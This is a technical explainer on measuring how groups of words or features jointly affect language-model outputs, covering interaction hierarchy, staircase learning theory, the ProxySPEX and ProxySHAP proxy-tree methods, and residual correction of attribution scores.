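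The main argument for strong heredity is that most variables have an arbitrary zero, as temperature does in degrees Celsius. A model that contains X₁X₂ but not X₁ implies that X₁ has no effect exactly when X₂ is zero. Adding a constant b to X₂ turns X₁X₂ into X₁X₂ + bX₁, which introduces the missing main effect. Bien and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is the default and that violations occur in special situations.

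Changing from xᵢ to pᵢ is a shift of the same kind, which is why an AND has lower-order terms in the Fourier transform. But masking gives some reason to treat zero as special, because xᵢ = 0 means the feature is absent. One sentence could well affect a model's output only when another is also present, so an AND effect without smaller AND effects is plausible. The argument for heredity is therefore weaker for Möbius coefficients than for ordinary regressions.

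The argument is stronger for Fourier coefficients. A parity of two features lacks lower-order terms only because the masks keep exactly half of the features on average. If the masks kept 70%, the orthonormal patterns would change, and the same parity would have coefficients of size 0.37 on each single feature and 0.84 on the pair. A lone Fourier coefficient on a large set requires the effects of its subsets to cancel exactly at the chosen masking rate, and there is no obvious reason to expect this in real models.

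Practical arguments also support heredity. Bien and colleagues cite David Cox's observation that variables with large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions. Their version of LASSO therefore limits the total size of a variable's interactions according to the size of its main effect. This restriction also tends to produce models that reuse variables. When eight fatty acids were used to identify the origin of olive oils, models with five nonzero coefficients needed an average of four acids with the restriction and six without it. The same restriction could simplify an explanation of a prompt by giving the reader fewer different words to consider.

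Heredity is also an empirical regularity. Li's dissertation, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (2006), examines 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once, and treats heredity as a property that earlier researchers had observed. Li also found that most active two-factor interactions were synergistic, so when the main effects raised the response, the interaction usually raised it further. Neural network training cannot explain a pattern in such experiments, but the algebra might, because factorial experiments commonly code the two levels of a factor as −1 and +1, as the Fourier transform does.

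### Learning large interactions from small ones

Training may still add to the hierarchy in neural networks. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. One was a parity of ten inputs, x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The other was a staircase that ends in the same parity:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

A five-layer network with 30 inputs, 20 of them irrelevant, learned the staircase almost perfectly, but the same network with the same settings made no real progress on the lone parity. During training on the staircase, the network's Fourier coefficients appeared first for the terms with the fewest variables, starting with x₁.

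Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. For the parity, knowing nine of the ten relevant inputs doesn't help predict the output, so there is almost nothing to guide the steps until the network has found all ten. For the staircase, x₁ is useful on its own. Once the network has learned x₁, it needs to find only one more input to learn x₁x₂, and the same is true of each longer term.

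Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the staircase property if every set of two or more features with a nonzero coefficient has a subset with exactly one feature fewer that also has a nonzero coefficient. The Staircase Rate applies nearly the same test to the k largest coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove that networks can learn any sparse function with the staircase property in a reasonable number of steps, as long as its nonzero coefficients are neither very large nor very small. But the proof is for an unusual network with sparse random connections, trained one layer at a time.

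A later result is closer to standard practice but requires less hierarchy. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider two-layer networks and ask which functions they can learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. The condition is that the sets with nonzero coefficients can be put in an order in which each set adds at most one feature that no earlier set contains. They prove that this is necessary and, apart from rare exceptions, sufficient. The function

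x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

meets the condition, since the single features come first and the set of four adds nothing new. Yet it has no pairs or triples. Networks can therefore learn a large interaction easily even when most of its subsets have no coefficients. (With a constant added, this function still scores 83% on all three hierarchy rates, because five of its six sets are the empty set and single features.)

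Larger gaps slow learning but don't prevent it. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap of a function as the largest number of new features that any set adds, when the sets are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of one, and a lone parity of four features has a leap of four. They conjecture that learning a function of n inputs takes on the order of n steps if its leap L is 1 or 2, and nᴸ⁻¹ steps if L is larger. With 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, a leap of one would take about a hundred steps and a leap of four about a million.

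In one of their experiments, a network with 100 inputs learned the sum of four parities, taken over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. It learned the parities one after another, with long plateaus in between. Their proof of the conjecture covers only certain functions, learned by two-layer networks with a modified training procedure.

These results make it plausible that trained networks have few lone high-order parities. They are less informative about ANDs, because an AND has a nonzero coefficient on every subset of its inputs and so satisfies the staircase condition regardless of training.

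The theory and the measurements also describe different things. The theory describes a function over all of a network's training inputs, and it assumes that input features are independent, but words depend on one another. The hierarchy rates measure how the model responds when an experimenter masks parts of one review. DistilBERT learned sentiment from intact reviews, so it could in principle have learned a function that is hierarchical over its training data but not over masked reviews.

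Studies of language models provide some support. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) created copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. They found that transformers learn low-order interactions first, and continue to learn higher-order ones after the error on low-order ones stops improving. *Position* (2026) reviews similar findings that a language model's predictions resemble the overall frequencies of single words early in training, then the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring words, and then of triples.

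*Position* also offers a simpler explanation, that models learn frequent patterns first and low-order patterns happen to be frequent. Either way, a model could learn small interactions before large ones without building the large ones from them. For example, it could learn a thousand pairs and then a thousand triples that contain none of those pairs. Butler and colleagues measured only finished models, so supporting the staircase explanation for masked prompts would require computing the hierarchy rates at several points during training and checking whether the subsets of a large interaction appear before the interaction itself.

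### Phrases whose words also matter alone

Language itself may be hierarchical. In an illustration by Butler and colleagues, the phrase "glaring plot holes" lowers a movie review's score by 70, while "embraces bold visuals" raises it by 57. "Glaring" and "holes" are negative words even outside the phrase, so they would plausibly have effects of their own. Lou and colleagues report that the salient AND interactions in language models often correspond to phrases, while OR interactions capture pieces of evidence that can substitute for each other.

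However, words that interact as a phrase may not matter individually. In the same illustration, "rarely drags" raises the score by 41, but "drags" alone is a complaint and "rarely" alone is neutral. Fourier coefficients cannot show whether each word has a separate effect, because an AND gives its members nonzero coefficients either way.

Möbius coefficients would be a better test. In the "never fails" example, both words and the pair have nonzero Möbius coefficients, so the interaction is hierarchical under both transforms. In the example of three sentences that are useful only together, only the triple has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, so all of the hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform. If hierarchy rates in real models stayed high under the Möbius transform, the algebra of ANDs could not be the reason.

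The evidence on this point is anecdotal. In Qin and colleagues' question about egg-laying, a set of four words and a pair within it both had large effects, but the four-word set's effect disappeared after a trivial change to the prompt.

The choice of tasks may also have favoured hierarchy. Sentiment depends heavily on single words, and Kang and colleagues found that additive surrogates fitted short reviews much better than HotpotQA questions. When an answer combines facts from several sentences, the model should respond less to any one of them alone, so the explanation from language predicts less hierarchy there. The algebraic explanation predicts no such difference as long as the interactions are ANDs. Measuring the rates on question answering under both transforms would help distinguish the two explanations.

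### Grouping words into phrases

Researchers also use "hierarchical" for explanations that follow the structure of a text, with words grouped into phrases, phrases into sentences and sentences into paragraphs. The method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is hierarchical in this sense, and it divides only the important parts of a text into smaller units. Sarpong and Commey note that such methods extend cleanly to language models but require choosing the granularity in advance.

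A hierarchy of interactions relates a set of features to its subsets, and the features can be far apart in the text. In another example from Butler and colleagues, a model diagnoses chronic myeloid leukemia from a medical record, and the explanation pairs the patient's age with immature cells found in a bone marrow biopsy. These two facts are in different sentences, so the shortest passage containing both also includes the blood counts between them.

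Grouping can also hide interactions. If an experimenter treats "never fails" as a single feature, masking it changes the score from 2 to 0, so the phrase has an effect of 2. That is correct for the whole phrase, but the explanation no longer includes the interaction of 5 or the negative effects of the two words. Hierarchy rates depend on the choice of features for the same reason. When the features are sentences, the subsets of a set of three are single sentences and pairs, so the rate doesn't measure any hierarchy among the words inside them.

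## How does hierarchy reduce the number of queries further?

SPEX decodes each set of features separately, so a large coefficient for "never" does not help it find the pair that contains "never". If interactions are hierarchical, an algorithm can instead build a large set one feature at a time. There are 75,287,520 sets of five among 100 features, but building one this way takes 490 comparisons, with 100 candidates for the first feature, 99 for the second and so on. All of these comparisons can use the same masked outputs, so they need no further queries.

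ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, and here each question is whether the mask keeps a particular feature. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, and run the language model on all of them.
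2. Fit boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the outputs. This sum is the proxy model.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. If it helps, re-estimate those coefficients with a regression on the language model's outputs.

Only the first step runs the language model.

### How a tree finds an interaction

The usual algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. It starts with all the masks in one group and tries splitting them on each feature, separating the masks that keep the feature from those that drop it. It chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the outputs within the two groups, then repeats this process on each group. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the average output of its masks.

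When the data contain every possible mask, a first split on feature i reduces the variance by F({i})². In the example of "never" and "fails", the reduction is 9/16 for "never" and 1/16 for "fails", so the tree splits on "never". The pair's coefficient accounts for 71% of the variance, but it doesn't affect the choice of feature until the second split. Adding "fails" raises the score from −1 to 2 when the mask keeps "never", and lowers it from 0 to −2 when the mask removes "never". The tree therefore splits both groups on "fails" and reproduces all four outputs.

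The same thing happens on a longer staircase. As before, pᵢ is −1 if the mask keeps feature i and +1 if it does not. Let the output be

p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃

At first, only feature 1 changes the average output. In the group of masks that drop feature 1, p₁ is 1 and the output becomes 1 + p₂ + p₂p₃, so feature 2 has an effect of its own. After a split on feature 2, feature 3 also has an effect of its own.

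If the output is only the parity p₁p₂, no single feature changes the average, so the algorithm splits on whichever feature, relevant or not, looks best by chance. A split on feature 1 would immediately reveal the effect of feature 2. But each split halves the number of masks, so a branch that starts with m masks can be split only about log₂ m times, or about 10 when m is 1,000.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved a formal version of this argument in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*. They assume that each feature is on or off independently with equal probability. They concede that this is unlikely to describe a real dataset, but it describes random masks exactly. Apart from special cases in which coefficients cancel, greedy trees can learn any function with the merged-staircase property from a number of examples that grows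 only with the logarithm of the number of features. For functions without the property, the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Their bound for a parity of two features implies that, with 100 features, a greedy tree fitted to seven million masks would still leave at least half of the variance unexplained on average.

ANDs have the merged-staircase property, so greedy trees can find them. In the example of three sentences that are useful only together, each sentence by itself accounts for a seventh of the variance, so a tree can split on any of them first.

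The first step can still have too small an effect to detect. Tan and his co-authors consider αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and show that the number of examples a greedy tree needs grows at least as fast as 1/α² when α is small. An AND of five features has a similar problem, because each feature alone accounts for only 1/31 of the AND's variance. If the AND contributes a fifth of the output's variance, each feature accounts for about 0.6% of the output's variance. With 1,300 masks, the largest share that any of 100 irrelevant features would account for by chance is about 0.5%.

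### Why the trees are boosted

A single tree represents sums inefficiently. Suppose ten words each shift a score by a different amount and don't interact. The tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations of those words, so 1,300 masks would give each leaf only about one output. Ten trees with one split each can represent the same function with 20 leaves, and each leaf would average over about 650 outputs.

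Boosting builds such a sum one tree at a time. It starts from the average output, fits a tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's predictions, called the learning rate, and repeats. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every tree fits the remaining errors perfectly, 50 trees leave 0.5% of the original error. A small learning rate reduces the influence of noise in any one tree. In a movie review, some trees can capture "never fails" and others "glaring plot holes", so each tree doesn't have to represent both.

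A random forest also contains many trees, but it averages them, so each tree has to fit the whole output. Butler and colleagues describe forests as ineffective at learning sums of staircases, citing *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021). That paper does not fully support this. It shows that single trees learn sums inefficiently, and that with continuous inputs the data they need grow at least exponentially with the number of relevant inputs. This happens because each leaf averages only its own outputs, without using what it shares with other leaves. But in simulations with 10 or 20 relevant inputs out of 50, forests improved much faster than single trees as the data grew, though still more slowly than the best possible method.

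Butler and colleagues also cite *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022), which proves that a method that grows several trees at once and adds their predictions can learn the parts of a sum separately. Boosting is similar but not the same, so the evidence for preferring it to forests is mainly experimental.

Butler and colleagues compared four proxies (LASSO, a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees) on movie reviews and on a synthetic function with a complete hierarchy. They built the function from ten random sets of five features and all their subsets, with random coefficients between −1 and 1. They report that boosted trees did far better than the other proxies. This is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because theirs had only one to three hidden layers, each with a quarter as many units as there were features. They suggest trying other proxies in future work.

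A different proxy would need its own method for extracting interactions. The Python library shapiq, which includes ProxySPEX, accepts only trees, not linear models, because it extracts the interactions from the structure of the trees.

### From trees to Fourier coefficients

The extraction starts at the leaves and works back to the first split. A leaf predicts a constant, so its only coefficient is F(∅), the value of the leaf. At a split on feature i, let L be the coefficients of the branch where feature i is absent and R those of the branch where it is present. The coefficients of the combined tree are

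F(T) = (L(T) + R(T)) / 2

F(T ∪ {i}) = (L(T) − R(T)) / 2

for every set T with a coefficient in either branch, counting a missing coefficient as 0.

Suppose a tree first splits on "fails" and predicts 0 if it is absent. If "fails" is present, the tree then splits on "never", predicting −2 if "never" is absent and +2 if it is present. This is the earlier example, except that "never" alone now scores 0 instead of −1.

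At the split on "never", L(∅) is −2 and R(∅) is 2. The coefficient of the empty set is therefore (−2 + 2) / 2 = 0, and that of "never" is (−2 − 2) / 2 = −2. These two coefficients make up R for the split on "fails", and L is the leaf value of 0.

| Set | L ("fails" absent) | R ("fails" present) | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 0 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |
| "fails" | – | – | (0 − 0) / 2 = 0 |
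| "never" | 0 | −2 | (0 − 2) / 2 = −1 |
| "never", "fails" | – | – | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 |

The tree's prediction is therefore −p(never) + p(never) · p(fails). When both words are present, each p is −1, so the prediction is 1 + 1 = 2, as it should be.

"Fails" has a coefficient of 0 even though the tree splits on it first, because keeping "fails" makes no difference to the output on average. A greedy algorithm would have started with "never" and produced a tree with four leaves instead of three, but the coefficients would be the same because they depend only on the predictions. Replacing the leaf for "fails" absent with a split on "never" that predicts 0 and −1 recovers the original example. The same steps then give −1/4, −3/4, −1/4 and 5/4, which match the coefficients calculated from the four outputs.

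The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the algorithm processes each tree separately and adds the results. Butler and colleagues take this procedure from *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024), which uses it to compute Shapley values quickly. They trace the recursion to work by Kushilevitz and Mansour in the early 1990s. Thies and colleagues later extracted interaction indices from trees with a different method that is orders of magnitude faster.

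A tree of depth d tests at most d features on any branch, so it has no coefficients for sets of more than d features. It has up to 2ᵈ leaves, each of which can contribute to 2ᵈ sets, so the number of coefficients is at most on the order of 4ᵈ. For 1,000 trees of depth five, the limit is about a million. Butler and colleagues try depth limits of three and five, as well as no limit. Without a limit, ProxySPEX can in principle find interactions among more than five features, which the basic guarantee for SPEX does not cover.

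### Keeping and refitting the largest coefficients

Most of the coefficients are tiny, and about 200 were enough in the two tasks that Butler and colleagues checked. shapiq instead keeps roughly enough coefficients to account for 95% of the variance of the trees' predictions.

The optional refit uses the trees only to decide which sets matter. The regression then has 200 parity patterns instead of 79 million, so it is routine with a few thousand masks. The refit can correct coefficients that the trees estimated badly, for example because boosting stopped too early, but it cannot add a set that the trees missed. Butler and colleagues keep the refit only if it lowers the error in cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the masks and testing on the remaining fifth.

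*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) adapts the same sequence of boosted trees, extraction and regression to Shapley values. Besides single features, it selects only interactions of odd size, because even-sized ones cancel out of Shapley values.

### How many masks to draw

Butler and colleagues set the number of masks to

α · n · log₂ n

with α between 2 and 8. The n · log n part is the heuristic from compressed sensing, and α absorbs everything that the heuristic leaves open, such as the order of the interactions and the level of noise.

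| Features (n) | Masks at α = 2 | Masks at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 858 | 3,432 |
| 100 | 1,329 | 5,315 |
| 300 | 4,937 | 19,749 |
| 512 | 9,216 | 36,864 |

For 100 features at ten queries a second, the queries for ProxySPEX take about two minutes at α = 2 and nine minutes at α = 8, compared with 52 minutes for SPEX with eight switches. But a long prompt still needs many queries. At α = 8, a 300-word review needs about 20,000, a number that Butler and colleagues consider prohibitive for large models.

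The theory of greedy trees does not justify the formula either. In the theorem on merged staircases, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of features but also with 2ˢ, where s is the number of features that affect the output. If 30 words of a review affect the output, 2ˢ is over a billion. The theorem is about single trees, and boosting presumably needs far fewer examples when the output is a sum of small interactions. None of the papers that Butler and colleagues cite proves this, so the practical way to test a budget is to check whether the surrogate predicts the outputs on new masks.

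Because ProxySPEX's masks are random and independent, a user who finds that R² is too low can draw a few hundred more and fit the trees again. SPEX needs complete groups of masks, and each additional switch roughly doubles its queries. ProxySPEX can also use existing data. To study how training images affect a classifier, Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 of other researchers' training runs, each on a random half of 50,000 images. That many runs corresponds to an α of only about 0.38.

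A smaller budget may also be enough for a simpler question. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX with α between 0.25 and 1 to find the ten features with the largest Shapley values, and report that it did better than KernelSHAP at these budgets.

### The savings over SPEX

The headline claim is that ProxySPEX needs about ten times fewer queries than SPEX for the same R². Butler and colleagues give the savings at three points for each of two tasks:

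| Task | Model | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | DistilBERT | 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times |
| Image captions | CLIP | 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7 times |

"About ten" is roughly right for the reviews and slightly too high for the captions. Both tasks used small models, the two for which Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy. For the question-answering tasks with Llama models, they compared the methods at equal query budgets and did not measure how many more queries SPEX would need to perform equally well. The tenfold reduction in queries is therefore unconfirmed for larger models, where it would matter most.

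Running time fell by less, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP. With the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster because its decoder needs little computation, while ProxySPEX has to fit boosted trees many times to choose its settings. It tries 18 combinations of settings, from three depth limits, three numbers of trees and two learning rates. With five rounds of cross-validation for each, it fits 90 sets of trees for one prompt, some with 5,000 trees. If queries took up nearly all of SPEX's running time on the reviews, a tenfold saving in queries and a threefold saving in time would mean that ProxySPEX spends about 70% of its time on the trees.

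This overhead does not depend on the size of the language model, so the saving in time should approach the saving in queries as models get slower. In one experiment with 96 features, each query tested a Llama model on 120 exam questions and took about 1.7 seconds. Butler and colleagues' 5,000 queries took about two and a half hours. SPEX with eight switches would have needed almost 15 hours for its queries, so an hour spent fitting trees would hardly change the comparison.

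### When the trees miss the interactions

Butler and colleagues also tested the four proxies on the synthetic function without hierarchy, in which ten random sets of five features have coefficients but their subsets have none. Boosted trees did badly, as the theory of greedy trees suggests. Unless the sets happen to overlap, no split reduces the variance until a branch has split on four members of the same set. With 100 features and arbitrary splits, the chance that a branch's first four splits all use features from one of the ten sets is about 1 in 78,000.

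The function is not inherently hard to learn. SPEX doesn't need the subsets, and ten coefficients of order five are within the limits of its code. Without noise, four switches should normally be enough, which takes 1,968 queries for 100 features. Neural networks might also do better than trees on such functions. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian cite a result that a two-layer network can learn a parity of two features from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, while greedy trees need exponentially many. But the results they cite for parities of five features involve far more examples.

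If a language model behaved like this function, its output would vary a great deal from mask to mask, yet LASSO would give every word a score near zero. The R² of ProxySPEX on new masks would also be near zero, and fitting it on a few thousand more masks would hardly help. ProxySPEX would still return a list of interactions, because some coefficients are always the largest, but the list would depend on which masks were sampled and would change in a second run with different masks. A user who saw only the list from one run could not tell that it was unreliable, so an explanation from ProxySPEX should always be reported with its R² on masks not used for fitting. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning when the trees fit poorly.

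A partial failure would be harder to notice. Suppose that hierarchical interactions account for 80% of the variance and isolated five-way interactions account for the other 20%. R² would level off near 0.8, and the interactions ProxySPEX listed would be real, but we could not tell from R² alone that the missing 20% came from a few large interactions. Running SPEX on the same prompt could help, but that would require the queries that ProxySPEX is supposed to save.

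Double negation is a plausible source of isolated interactions in language. In "It is not true that the film is not good", masking either "not" reverses the meaning, and masking both restores it. If a sentiment model handled this perfectly, with the other words in place, its score would be a pure parity of the two words, so neither would have any effect on average. In real models, one "not" will usually lower the score more than the other, which gives the trees a first split, but finding that split takes many more masks if the difference is small.

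## Can the errors of a proxy model be corrected?

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, which match the language model's only as far as the trees fit it. Suppose we fit the three-leaf tree from the earlier extraction example to the original model for "never" and "fails". The tree predicts 0 for "never" alone, where the model scores −1, and matches the model on the other three masks. The tree's interaction between the two words is 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 = 4, but the model's is 5.

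The missing 1 can be found in the tree's errors. Subtracting the tree's predictions from the model's outputs leaves a residual of −1 for "never" alone and 0 for the other masks. The residual has an interaction of its own, 0 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The two parts add up to 5 because the indices are linear:

φ(f) = φ(g) + φ(f − g)

Here f is the model, g is the proxy and φ is the score of some set of features. The proxy's score, φ(g), can be computed exactly from its trees. The residual's score, φ(f − g), depends on the model's output for every mask, so for a long prompt it has to be estimated from a sample of masks. Any method that estimates interactions without a proxy could do this, because the residual is also a value function.

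### Estimating interactions without a proxy

One such method, permutation sampling, adds the features in random orders, as in the definition of the Shapley value. For the Shapley interaction index, an order provides information about a pair only if the two features are next to each other. With 100 features, a given pair is adjacent in 2% of orders, and the three features of a given triple are adjacent in 0.06%.

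Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this waste by rewriting the index as a weighted sum of outputs:

φ(S) = Σ γ(|T|, |S ∩ T|) · [ f(T) − f(∅) ], over all masks T

The weight γ depends only on how many features the mask keeps and how many of them belong to S, so each query can update the scores of all sets at once. The estimates are unbiased (right on average), but they have high variance. With random half-masks, for example, the Banzhaf score of a pair is the average of the outputs, each multiplied by +4 or −4. If the outputs are typically about 10 above the fully masked output, each query contributes about +40 or −40. After 5,000 queries, the average still has an error of about 0.57, which is too large to detect an interaction of 0.5.

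In tests with DistilBERT on movie reviews of 14 words, SHAP-IQ was much more accurate than permutation sampling, but a regression estimated Faith-Shap scores better than SHAP-IQ did. On a synthetic function with 30 features, SHAP-IQ did better than the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

*SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces the variance by sorting the outputs into groups. For "never" and "fails", one group might contain the outputs for masks that keep seven features, including "never" but not "fails". The algorithm averages the outputs within each group and combines the averages with known weights, so differences between the groups no longer add noise. For each set of features, every query belongs to one group, and the same queries can be used to estimate several orders and indices. But with 100 features, a triple has 784 groups, so 5,000 queries would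 give each group only about six outputs on average.

Regression takes a different approach. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, show that the pairwise scores of the Shapley interaction index solve a weighted least-squares problem, as Shapley values do. The result is an approximation built up one order at a time. If the fully masked output is 0, the approximation with pairs is

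g₂(T) = g₁(T) − ½ · Σ φ({i, j}), over all pairs with exactly one member in T

where g₁ adds up the Shapley values of the features in T. In the invented example, the Shapley values of "never" and "fails" are 1.5 and 0.5, and their interaction is 5. For "never" alone, g₂ is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and for "fails" alone it is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, both correct.

The proof covers only pairs. For larger sets, KernelSHAP-IQ relies on conjectures that experiments support. Like other regressions of this kind, it has one unknown per set of features, which makes 166,750 unknowns for sets of up to three among 100 features. The method can be very accurate when queries far outnumber unknowns, but running that many queries is rarely practical for triples in a long prompt.

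### Correcting the scores of single features

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a proxy, compute its single-feature scores exactly, and use a sampling method like SHAP-IQ only for the residual. The variance then depends on the size of the proxy's errors instead of the size of the outputs. In the example with outputs around 10, a proxy that is typically off by 1 would reduce the error after 5,000 queries from 0.57 to 0.057.

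They tested this on eight tabular datasets, with 40 queries per feature. The average relative squared error of the Shapley values was 0.000135 with boosted trees as the proxy, compared with 0.000876 for KernelSHAP and 0.000457 for Leverage SHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP. But with few queries, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

The correction must use language model outputs that the proxy was not trained on. Trees fit their training masks more closely than new ones, so the residuals on the training masks are too small and the correction is too weak. In an extreme case, where the proxy is linear and fitted to the same masks by a suitable weighted regression, the correction to the Shapley values is exactly zero.

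Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the masks into ten parts and train ten proxies, each on nine of the parts. They correct each proxy with the part it wasn't trained on, which makes the estimates unbiased, and average the ten results. With tree proxies, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and type of score. Reusing the same masks for training and correction typically made the error 1.8 times larger, but was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

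### Reading interactions from the leaves

Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP extends the correction to interactions. It draws masks so that every mask size is equally likely, runs the model on them and fits boosted trees to the outputs. It then computes the chosen index directly from the trees. If the user wants the correction, it also estimates the residual part from the same outputs.

A leaf predicts some value c for masks that keep every feature in a set R and no feature in a set L. It affects the score of S only if all members of S appear on the path to the leaf, in either R or L. Its contribution to the Shapley interaction index is then

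c · (−1)ᵘ / [ (a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a) ]

where u is the number of members of S in L, and a and b are the numbers of features in R and L that do not belong to S.

In the tree at the start of this section, the leaf for "fails" without "never" has c = −2 and u = 1, with a and b both 0, so it contributes +2 to the pair's interaction. The leaf for both words also contributes +2. The third leaf contributes nothing, because "never" is not on its path. The total is 4, which matches the interaction given earlier for this tree.

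Scoring one set takes a single pass over the leaves. For a tree of depth 10, the Fourier extraction in ProxySPEX can produce up to 4¹⁰ (more than a million) coefficients, while each path through the tree contains only 45 pairs and 120 triples. On nine tabular datasets, the new extraction was between two and more than 10,000 times faster, except for triples in trees of depth three, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster.

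Thies and colleagues found that the time ProxySHAP saved over ProxySPEX became less noticeable as each query took longer, so the speed matters less for large language models. But fast extraction also removes the need to discard small coefficients. They found that ProxySPEX's scores approached ProxySHAP's as it kept more of its coefficients. On a dataset with 85 features, ProxySPEX's scores hardly improved when it kept enough coefficients to make up 99.9% of their total squared size, because it still discarded over 48% of them.

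### Why the correction fails for larger sets

Suppose that the masks are independent and every size is equally likely. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the residual estimate for a Shapley interaction of order k is then at most on the order of

B² · nᵏ⁻¹ / m, for k of at least 2

where m is the number of queries and B is the largest residual. For single features, log n replaces nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 features and triples, nᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000, so the budget has to be far larger than 10,000 queries. ProxySPEX uses at most about 5,300 for a prompt of that length.

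The growth comes from rare masks with large weights. The mask that keeps only a triple's three features has a weight of 1/98 in the triple's score, but the chance of drawing it is about 1 in 16 million. To be right on average, the estimator has to multiply the residual on this mask by 166,650 whenever it is drawn.

The table lists the worst-case errors for 100 features, calculated from the paper's exact variance formula. Each error is one standard deviation, given as a fraction of the largest residual.

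| Order | Error after 10,000 queries | Queries needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 577,000 |

A better proxy does not change this trade-off much, because halving every residual halves both the noise and the error that the correction is meant to remove. The correction also adds noise to all 161,700 triples. Without it, the trees give a score of exactly 0 to any triple whose members never share a path, which is usually close to the true value if interactions are sparse.

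The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction helped with pairs for up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse above 30 features, even with large budgets. The correction is therefore mainly worth using for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

The same advice applies to Banzhaf interactions, where the correction helped even less. With 35,000 queries, it stopped improving the scores for pairs at about 35 features. Thies and colleagues link this to a factor of 4ᵏ in the variance. But at 35 features, their exact formulas give a smaller variance for Banzhaf pairs than for Shapley pairs, so the factor cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps the trees leave less error to correct, because Banzhaf scores depend mostly on masks of medium size.

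The variance bound does not strictly apply to ProxySHAP, because it reuses its training masks for the correction. Thies and colleagues report that reusing the masks worked better than splitting them into one set for the proxy and another for the correction. They present this as confirming an observation by Witter and colleagues, who nevertheless recommend cross-fitting unless running time is the main concern. The two results are compatible, because a single split gives the proxy fewer masks to learn from, while ten-fold cross-fitting trains each proxy on 90% of them. Cross-fitting might therefore improve the correction for interactions too.

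For a prompt with 100 sentences, improving the proxy is more practical than correcting it. In the experiments, tuning the trees' settings made ProxySHAP substantially more accurate without further queries. On the largest inputs, 2,000 shallow trees did much better than the default of 100 deeper ones.

### What the benchmark covers

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with earlier methods on 54 datasets, most of them tabular.

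| Input | Datasets | Explained model | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with up to 25 columns | 22 | TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 12–25 |
| Larger tables | 24 | Boosted trees | 30–1,776 |
| Images | 5 | Image classifiers | 14–25 |
| Molecules | 2 | Graph neural networks | 25–35 |
| Movie reviews | 1 | DistilBERT | 14 |

The paper measures relative mean squared error, the sum of the squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores, so giving every set a score of 0 gives an error of 1. It plots the errors as curves, without a table of values, and describes the improvement over earlier methods as often several orders of magnitude.

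For triples, ProxySHAP had the lowest error throughout with one of its two proxies, boosted trees or a linear model with interaction terms. For pairs, KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had lower error when there were about 30 features and many queries, so the paper's claim that ProxySHAP has the lowest error at both small and large query budgets doesn't always hold.

The comparison with ProxySPEX is not entirely fair. Both methods used the same boosted trees with default settings, whereas Butler and colleagues tune the settings for each prompt. Using identical trees isolates the effect of the extraction, but it doesn't show how ProxySPEX performs with tuned settings. However, in the experiments with more than 1,000 features, better settings improved ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX.

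There is little evidence about language. The only language dataset has 14-word reviews, short enough to run every mask. The largest input, with 1,776 features, comes from a table. For every dataset with more than 35 features, the explained model is itself a set of boosted trees, which should be unusually easy for a tree proxy to imitate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of models. These include synthetic functions with 70 and 90 features and the image-text model CLIP with 60 to 72, but not a model that generates text.

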